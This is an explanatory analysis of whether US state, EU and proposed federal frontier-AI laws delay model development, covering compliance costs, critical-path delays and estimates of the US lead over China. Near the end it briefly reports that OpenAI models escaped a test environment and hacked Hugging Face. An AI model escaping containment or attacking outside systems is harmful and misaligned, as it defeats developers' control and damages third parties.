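# Do licensing, red-teaming mandates and disclosure rules slow frontier AI development?

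## What do the rules require, and what counts as slowing development?

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Since 2024, the European Union and three US states have passed laws aimed at these developers, mainly out of concern that a model might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, carry out cyberattacks with little human involvement, or escape its developer's control. The laws require companies to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and, in some places, test their models. Bills before the US Congress would go further, and one would require companies to get official permission before releasing a model.

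Opponents argue that licensing, red-teaming and disclosure rules take up time that a company or country in a race cannot spare. Judging that claim requires being clear about what the rules require and what "slowing" means, because a rule can add expense without causing delay, or delay a model's release while the research behind it continues at the same pace.

Most of these laws distinguish frontier models from ordinary ones by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rules apply. The usual US threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those spent on later modifications of the model. The EU threshold is 10^25. Computation is only a rough measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it when planning a training run, long before anyone can test what the finished model can do.

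### Disclosure, red-teaming and licensing

A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish or report something, but the developer does not need official approval to proceed. A typical rule, in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a company releasing a new frontier model to post a transparency report on its website by the day of release. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

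Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model do harm or reveal dangerous abilities, so that the developer can find and fix weaknesses. A red-teaming mandate makes this compulsory. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, for instance, requires providers of the most capable models to carry out and document "adversarial testing". The tests take time, but after they are done the company still decides whether to release the model.

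Under licensing, nobody may train, use or release a model until an authority approves it. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in Congress in December 2026, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Officials can also gain this control without a statute, which is known as de facto licensing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, say the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

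### The laws already passed

| Law | Who it covers | What they must do | Start and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for those with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it; post a transparency report by the day of release; report critical incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026; $1 million per violation |
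| New York RAISE Act | The same thresholds, for models with a link to New York; academic research is exempt | Nearly the same, with incident reports within 72 hours and a registration with the state | 1 January 2027; $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Similar framework duties, plus evaluation by a third party | Became law in 2026 |
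| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, and of smaller ones that the European Commission designates | Test the model adversarially, assess and reduce risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the four laws makes a release wait for an official's approval, partly because of which proposals survived the political process. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine state, international and industry frameworks, found that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.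 The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York left out that requirement.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are very similar. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that they use the same compute threshold, the same $500 million revenue threshold for "large" developers and the same definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. Both require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply and how they decide on deployment. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. Every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, must also publish a transparency report, but may include it in the "system card" or "model card" that companies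 already usually issue with a new model. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Faegre Drinker's law-firm briefing *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025).

Neither state orders any particular test, as Gluck points out, but California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A company that writes "we test for weapons-related abilities before every release" into its framework is therefore legally obliged to run that test, even when a rival is about to launch. Both laws also require the framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal deployment, which is the developer's use of its own model before or without public release. In California, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months.

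New York's registration duty is less like a licence than it looks. A large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file with the Department of Financial Services to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement lists only names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. The developer must renew it every two years and pay a share of the programme's running costs. Operating without a filing carries a penalty of $1,000 a day.

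The states differ on outside evaluation. According to CSIS, versions of both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act included mandatory third-party evaluation, but legislators removed it before passage, in New York after fierce opposition. The final laws only require companies to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept the evaluation requirement in SB 315. Of the state laws, SB 315 therefore has the most obvious potential to add a step before release, since an outside evaluator needs access, time with the model and someone at the company to answer questions.

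California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on 18 November 2026 that would require independent safety testing through training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. These are proposals, but the state has already enacted two supporting laws. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors.

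The EU rules combine testing with disclosure to a regulator. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and protect the model from theft. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* traces the duty to report serious incidents to Article 55(1)(c) and argues that uncertainty about the duty's scope contributes to underreporting. A voluntary Code of Practice details one way to meet these obligations. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to writing a framework much like the Californian one and sending the EU's AI Office a report on each model, in principle before the model goes on the European market. They can launch the model without the office's approval of the report. The EU rules also cover a wider range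 of risks than the US laws, as CSIS observes, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, so a European assessment can involve work that a Californian one does not.

### Three proposals in Congress

By Hashim and colleagues' count, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime, and give the government some power to block a dangerous model. They would also leave stronger state laws in force. Only the MONITOR Act would make approval a general condition of release.

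If the law requires government approval, an overworked regulator who does nothing holds up every model. A law that only gives the government power to block models delays only the ones that officials stop, so a regulator's inaction holds up none. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. It would use independent verification organisations for the testing, so the wait would depend on their capacity as well as the government's.

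The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original in July 2026, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties. Every developer above 10^26 operations would publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. In the top tier, where the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, developers would retain an independent verification organisation for continuous assessment. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary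 determination and for 90 days on a full written finding. Consecutive orders could therefore last 135 days before the Secretary needed a fresh finding. The July version also barred federal officials from restricting a model on such grounds through any other procedure, which would have ruled out some forms of de facto licensing.

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November without Obernolte's formal support. The July bill would have barred new state obligations in the areas it covered. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the revision would displace only weaker state laws and that its full text had not yet been released. According to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive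 self-improvement.

Two Democrats and a Republican released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on 2 December. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government-set standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues do not call this licensing, and formally the government's power is a veto. But a developer could not launch a model until the evaluators had tested it, so a slow evaluation could delay the launch much as a slow licence application would.

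Another clause of the SAFE draft is meant to slow development. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast a model's capabilities grow or the inputs used to build it. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, also lists civil penalties among the draft's contents.

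None of the three is law, and their prospects are hard to predict. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In September, a separate group of senators was negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but had not published a text, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

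### Cost, release delay and development delay

People who say that a rule "slows AI" may mean any of several effects. One is compliance cost, the money and staff time that a developer spends on the rule beyond what it would have spent anyway. New York's registration form imposes almost only this cost, since someone has to fill it in but it is hard to see how that could delay a model.

Release delay is the extra calendar time before outside users get a model. A measure of it must specify which users, because many developers use staged release, giving a model to selected customers before the public. A rule might therefore postpone only the public launch. Similarly, a European rule might postpone the launch only in Europe.

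Development delay is the extra calendar time a developer takes to reach a given level of capability, whether or not it releases anything. It matters most to the argument about a race, because a company's lead over a rival depends on when each reaches the same level of capability. A limit on capability growth like the one in the SAFE draft would delay development by design. A transparency report due on launch day could delay development only indirectly, for example if researchers had to stop work on the next model to write it.

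Compliance spending can delay development when it uses scarce resources. Taking specialist engineers or a large block of computing power away from a training run might postpone it, while hiring another lawyer does not. An estimate of compliance costs in dollars does not show which resources were used.

### The critical path

A required step that takes 30 days may delay a project by less than 30 days, or not at all. Extra time causes delay only if it falls on the project's critical path, the chain of steps that determines the finishing date.

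Suppose a model finishes training on day 0 and the company needs 20 days to prepare the launch, including pricing, documentation and server capacity. Without any rule, the model comes out on day 20. If a rule requires a 30-day safety review that also starts on day 0, the launch moves to day 30, a release delay of 10 days. In general, if a review of length R and preparation of length P start together, the delay is R − P when the review is longer and zero otherwise. A 15-day review would take staff time and fees but would not delay the launch.

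The answer is sensitive to details that rarely appear in a headline about a "30-day review":

- If the reviewers insist on the final product, so that the review can start only when preparation ends, the two steps run one after the other. The launch falls on day 50 and the full 30 days are delay.
- If the reviewers can start on a nearly finished version 10 days before training ends, they are done on day 20 and the delay disappears.
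- If a 15-day review borrows the engineers who were preparing the launch, and preparation stretches from 20 days to 26, the delay is 6 days even though the review itself ended long before.
- If the 30-day review finds a fault that takes 12 days to fix and 5 to check again, the launch slips to day 47, a delay of 27 days.

These figures measure only the delay to release. If the research team starts its next training run on day 5 in every case, development is not delayed. But suppose the rule also forbids internal deployment until the review ends, and the company wanted to use the new model in its own research from day 0. The same 30-day review then postpones public release by 10 days and internal use by 30, because internal use doesn't require launch preparation. How much this delays the next model depends on how much the research relies on the new one. The SAFE draft's coverage of internal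 deployment may therefore affect the speed of development more than its power over releases does.

### Compared with what?

Compliance cost, release delay and development delay are all measured against what the developer would have spent or done without the rule. Comparing with a company that does no safety work would exaggerate the effect, since every leading developer does some. If the company in the earlier example runs 25 days of its own safety tests alongside launch preparation, it would release on day 25 without the rule. If the official 30-day review runs over the same period, the rule adds 5 days instead of the 10 calculated earlier. If the reviewers want to see the company's test results first, the review begins on day 25, the launch falls on day 55, and the rule adds 30 days.

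By late 2026, frontier developers had already agreed to substantial safety testing voluntarily. CSIS lists pre-release evaluation agreements between CAISI and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. AP reports that in September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that included safety assessments by internal and external auditors. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors. If a statute required an outside audit in 2027, many of these contracts would already be in place. The statute's effect on those companies would be the difference between the audit they had arranged and the one the law required.

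Developers also slow themselves down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026, in a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If a federal licensing law had taken effect that autumn, a simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed the delay to the law.

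The baseline is hard to determine, partly because companies act on the rules they expect as well as those in force. The September accord left open the possibility of later regulation, and a firm may hire auditors in the hope of influencing or preventing a law. Some apparently voluntary behaviour is therefore an early effect of regulation, and treating it all as baseline would understate the eventual law's burden. Voluntary practice can also lapse. A developer that tests for 25 days while it is comfortably ahead may cut that to 10 when a competitor catches up, so a rule requiring 25 days might have no effect in the first year but delay releases in the second. For a new federal law, the baseline also includes whatever California, New York, Illinois and the EU already require of the same company, so a duty that repeats SB 53 adds much less than its text alone would suggest.

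## How long must a delay be to matter in a race?

How much a 30-day delay matters depends on how far ahead the delayed developer was. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that US labs are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Associated Press, published by WPXI). He was explaining why a six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run was a substantial concession, so he had a reason to describe the leads as short. Outside measurements mostly agree with him, and they put the US lead over Chinese models closer to six months than to 12.

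### The gap between US developers

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it can show when each company reached a given level. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0. Google passed that level on 18 November with Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 154.0. Anthropic roughly matched GPT-5 on 24 November, three and a half months after its release, with Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 149.9. OpenAI then released GPT-5.2, which scores 152.0, on 11 December. The error ranges of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 overlap so much that their order is uncertain.

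The leaders were just as close a year later. In late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its composite index, against 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 50 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. There is no sensible way to convert a one-point difference into weeks of lead.

Developers release new flagship models often enough to reverse their order in the race. By Epoch AI's release dates, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 came out 98 and then 28 days apart, and Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 came out 75 and then 111 days apart. Google took almost eight months to get from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, with upgraded previews in between. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. Many of these releases are upgrades to an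 existing model, whereas OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But customers choose among the models on sale, and a developer often replaces its best one after only one to four months.

### The gap between the United States and China

Since 2023, US developers have built every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

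CAISI gets similar results with a method borrowed from school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which raises a 50% chance to 91%. To express a gap in months, it finds the US model with about the same ability and compares release dates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and was therefore six months behind. An earlier CAISI evaluation (2026) had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier.

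Several other estimates compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the two comparisons largely overlap. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

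The range is similar for cyberattack skills, which worry regulators most immediately. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found recent open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

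### Why the estimates differ

A gap in benchmark scores doesn't measure how far behind a model is in time, and it shrinks when the questions are easy for every model. Some popular rankings suggest almost no gap. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models only 3% behind on a benchmark called LiveBench. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the gap can depend on the test. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model scored 98.6%, between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 97.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% and 78.0% for the other two.

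Rankings based on human votes also make the gaps between models look smaller. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) lists ratings from Arena, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449. On this chess-style scale, a 54-point difference means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 58 times in 100. When Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did well in Arena's tests that July, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which warned that tougher safety rules could slow US labs as China accelerated. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5. That test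 is narrow, but it measures performance on difficult work instead of readers' preferences.

Keeping test questions secret matters too, because developers can tune a model to published ones, deliberately or not. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI used an unpublished software test and found it well below the older Opus 4.6. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of it relied on private questions or answers, the gap between closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. The firm also changed the tests' subject matter, so secrecy may explain only part of the increase.

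The measured US lead also depends on which dates are compared. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 equalled a US model that was 3.4 months old. But a much stronger US model was already on sale, and nobody could yet know how long Chinese developers would take to match it. Release dates also don't show what companies are using internally. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that US labs often hold their best models for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds about two months to the US lead, based on the writer's personal estimate.

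The gap between US and Chinese labs may be widening again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) suggested in late November that it could reach nine months, because Chinese labs were losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of US models they had been training on. That is a forecast, and six months is still a reasonable round number for estimating a delay's effect.

### What a 30-day review does to a six-month lead

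Suppose a leader is 180 days ahead of its rival. In each generation of models, a review adds D days to the leader's critical path, and the rival is delayed r days for reasons of its own. If the delays accumulate, the remaining lead after n generations is 180 − n(D − r) days.

| Case | Lead lost | Lead left |
|---|---|---|
| One 30-day review, with all other work waiting for it | 30 days | 150 days |
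| Three generations, and each review holds up the start of the next model | 90 days | 90 days |
| Three generations, but work on the next model continues during each review | 30 days | 150 days |
| One review that runs alongside 20 days of launch preparation | 10 days | 170 days |
| One review that runs alongside 30 or more days of launch preparation | None | 180 days |
| Any number of reviews, with the rival waiting 30 days each time as well | None | 180 days |

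The same rule can therefore cause anything from no delay to a three-month delay, and the largest factor is whether the delays accumulate. If the research team keeps working during the review, every model appears 30 days late, but the lateness does not grow. Delays add up only if the next model cannot start, or cannot progress normally, until the review of the last one is over.

In that worst case the lead runs out after six generations, so it runs out sooner when releases are more frequent. If a generation takes 120 days of work, the 30-day review stretches it to 150, and the rival draws level after 900 days, or about two and a half years. If a generation takes 48 days, like the latest interval at Anthropic, the rival draws level after 468 days. A rule that required a new review for every minor upgrade could therefore do far more damage to the lead than one that applied only to major new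 models.

Two US companies under the same federal law would normally wait equally long, so the delay would not change which one is ahead. That would change if one company's review took 30 days and the other's took 60, so uneven waits can harm competition more than long but equal ones. A Chinese company is outside the law's reach, and the simplest assumption is that it doesn't wait at all.

That assumption may be too simple, because Chinese developers learn from US models once they are public. They train on the models' outputs, which is called distillation, and copy methods that have already worked. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by IFP, a US think tank, that the top US labs' roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give them a 13-month lead, and that distillation closes about half of that lead. If US labs released their models later, Chinese labs would also learn from them later.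 If half of each 30-day delay passed through to Chinese labs, the three-generation loss would be 45 days instead of 90. Nobody has measured the real share, and IFP had little direct evidence to calibrate its estimate.

A one-month lead also matters more when progress is fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. At that rate, a 30-day delay puts a developer as far behind in capability as a 60-day delay did in 2025.

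### A company's lead and a country's lead

A delay that knocks one company out of first place may hardly affect its country's lead. Suppose that US lab A is six months ahead of the best Chinese model and US lab B is five months ahead. If only A is delayed by three months, it falls two months behind B, but the national lead shrinks by just one month because B now has the best US model. A law that delayed both labs by three months would keep A ahead of B but cut the national lead from six months to three.

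Even a few weeks' delay can be commercially decisive. If a model would be the best on the market for 48 days until a rival's next launch, a 30-day delay leaves it only 18. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with the small gaps between labs in the benchmark data.

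People who think the US can adopt safety rules without losing its lead over China see that lead as having a firmer basis. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the US advantage in computing power at about tenfold, equates that to one or two years, and concludes that the effect of safety rules is too small to matter. In an earlier statement, Amodei similarly called chip sales to China a bigger risk to US leadership than a single state law covering only the largest companies. However, the measured gap is well short of one or two years, and any delay a rule causes reduces that gap, not the lead predicted from computing power.

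Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump has opposed slowing down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". If the first country to reach some level of AI gains a permanent advantage, then keeping the lead above zero matters most. A three-month delay would still leave a country with a six-month lead ahead, but it would cut a four-month lead, the smallest in Epoch AI's record, to one month, which is less than the disagreement between the estimates. If AI instead spreads gradually through the economy and the military, a few months either way should matter much less. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to permit a slowdown, and none of them had a clear answer.

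Others see delay as the purpose of a rule. In a September passage quoted in the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment (making models behave as intended). A 30-day review before release would provide little of that time. In the worst case above, it adds three months over three generations. If research continues during the review, it adds none, although the review may still catch a dangerous fault. ChinaTalk distinguishes longer testing before release from "pacing", which would slow the growth of capabilities, for instance by limiting computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research.

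## What do disclosure rules cost?

Nobody appears to have measured how much a frontier developer spends complying with a disclosure law. Most estimates for similar reporting duties fall between three weeks and seven months of one person's time in the first year. That is little work for a company that trains frontier models, and critics worry at least as much about lawsuits, leaked secrets and conflicting state laws.

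### The work that SB 53 creates

California's SB 53 is the best law to study because it has applied since January 2026. The biggest document it requires is the safety framework. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer protects unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft and how it responds to safety incidents. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish a justification.

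The report on each new model is shorter. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less only have to state basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Someone could write these up in an afternoon. Larger developers must also summarize their risk assessments. Developers must also report on substantially modified models, so the work grows with the number of launches.

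| Duty | Before the law | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Several leading developers published one | Required subjects, a yearly review and a legal duty to follow it |
| Report on each model | Developers usually issued a system card or model card, in widely varying detail | Minimum contents and a deadline on launch day |
| Summary of risks from internal use | No channel to the state existed | A confidential summary, normally every three months |
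| Incident reports | Developers chose what to reveal | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Whistleblower channel | General state law already protected employees who reported violations | An anonymous channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it |

Developers also need lawyers to check what they publish. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they have to describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a briefing from the law firm ZwillGen, warned that companies might have to overhaul their existing policies, partly because a misleading statement could now lead to a penalty.

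Anthropic expected SB 53 to cause less disruption. In a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the bill, the company wrote that SB 53 would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices. Anthropic supported the bill, so it had a reason to make compliance sound easy, but the frameworks and system cards it cited were already public.

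OpenAI already had a safety policy called the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it says explains how its practices line up with regulatory requirements, according to Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026). Writing the second document is a compliance cost, but most of the testing behind it belongs to the baseline.

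Before passing the bill, legislators removed some of the costlier duties, including outside audits starting in 2030 and a requirement that developers publish their assessments of risks from internal use. Developers may still face more work, because California officials have not decided how much detail a framework needs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists this among the choices still open.

### The official estimates

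The legislature's fiscal analyses of SB 53 estimate the state's costs but not the developers'. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported in August that the state's Justice Department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for eight staff and outside consultants to review incident reports, investigate and enforce the law. Another $2.5 million would go to planning a public computing cluster, which is unrelated to compliance. Later amendments moved the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, whose costs the legislature estimated in the low millions of dollars a year.

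The closest official estimate of the burden on developers comes from a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. It would have covered companies planning a training run above 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53, as well as owners of very large computing clusters. They would have had to notify the department of their plans every quarter, then answer its questions about security, red-teaming results and other safety matters within 30 days. The Federal Register notice (2024) estimates the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, but doesn't explain how that figure was calculated.

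The notice also says that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. Rinehart (2025) divided the 5,000 hours by 15 and got 333 per company, in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. If only five companies had to report, the total would be 1,000 hours each. Three business groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The chief executive of Pundi X, a cryptocurrency payments company, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, but Pundi X is not a frontier developer and has no obvious basis for the estimate.

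California's estimate of the time needed for privacy risk assessments has a clearer method but is less closely related to frontier AI. Under the state's consumer privacy rules, businesses that sell personal data or use it in certain sensitive ways must assess the risks to consumers. After talking to people in the industry, economists working for the state estimated that this would take each business 120 hours in the first year. They assumed that it would take 18 to 36 hours in later years, or 15% to 30% of the first-year time.

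The estimate converts hours into dollars at an hourly wage of $56.40, the simple average of the rates for office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61). Using a simple average implies that each group does a third of the work. At 120 hours per business, the total is $6,768. Rinehart points out that a business hiring consultants at $148 an hour would pay $17,760 for the same number of hours.

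The federal and privacy figures are for other kinds of rules, so they are only comparisons for frontier safety laws. The federal rule was aimed at the same companies as SB 53, but it called for confidential answers, while SB 53 requires a public framework that the company must then follow. The privacy rules could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses, most of them very different from frontier developers. Judging whether a model could help build a weapon is harder than describing how a shop uses its customers' data, so 120 hours is probably too low for a first safety framework. The extra work might be less for a company that already has one.

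Official burden estimates also have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The office found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

### What happened when AEI asked chatbots

Rinehart suspected that officials were underestimating the work, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a company's compliance officer and estimate the hours. The estimates covered the federal rule, the privacy risk assessments and a related California rule that lets consumers opt out of automated decisions.

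| Hours per company | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Privacy risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting on large models, first year | 333 (Rinehart's division) | 280 | Claude 1,140, Grok 380 |

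Rinehart concluded that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than the official sources. Their answers support that for California's later-year costs, where all three exceeded the official range, but not for the first year. ChatGPT's range for the risk assessment includes the official 120 hours. Its estimate for the federal rule was below the official figure, and Claude's was four times ChatGPT's.

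The chatbots' estimates would have been unreliable even if they had agreed more closely. The rules were new or still proposals, so the chatbots had no timesheets from companies that had done the work. They were also trained on much of the same text, including lobbyists' complaints about red tape, so similar answers from all three would not be independent evidence.

The research that inspired the exercise used interviews to simulate 1,052 real people, then compared the simulations with those people's own attitudes and behaviour. Rinehart's exercise had no such check. A similar test would ask chatbots to estimate the hours needed to comply with an older rule, then compare their answers with the hours companies had recorded. Until someone does that, the exercise is mainly useful for finding tasks that an official estimate may have left out, such as staff training. Rinehart himself calls all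 the estimates "heroic" and the chatbots' answers a "gut check".

The disagreement makes little difference to the question of delay. Claude's 1,140 hours, the highest figure in the table, is a little over half a full-time job and would cost about $115,000 at California's rate for lawyers. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the work would occupy fewer than six people. They could do most of it while engineers trained and tested the model, so it would rarely delay a release. The exception is the report due on launch day, which could hold up a release if the people who ran the tests were too busy to write up the results.

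### What has happened since January 2026

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyberattack risk. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI denied the allegation but admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous.

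By September the group was alleging at least three breaches. It said OpenAI had promised a risk level from one to three in each of four categories under its new Frontier Governance Framework, but had published none for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, and said it was complying with the law. Neither allegation is known to have led to a fine.

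A watchdog can make such a comparison from public documents, but the state has no routine check of its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Weak enforcement also keeps compliance costs low, so the same rules may cost more under a stricter regulator than they did in 2026.

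The most serious incident of the year came in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, which generally count a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly summaries of incident reports in January 2027, which should show more clearly how often companies have to file reports.

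No developer is known to have blamed SB 53 for a late release. In August, OpenAI asked California to go further, a year after lobbying against the bill. This suggests that OpenAI can manage the existing duties, but it doesn't show that every developer can do so easily. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's head start by hindering competitors.

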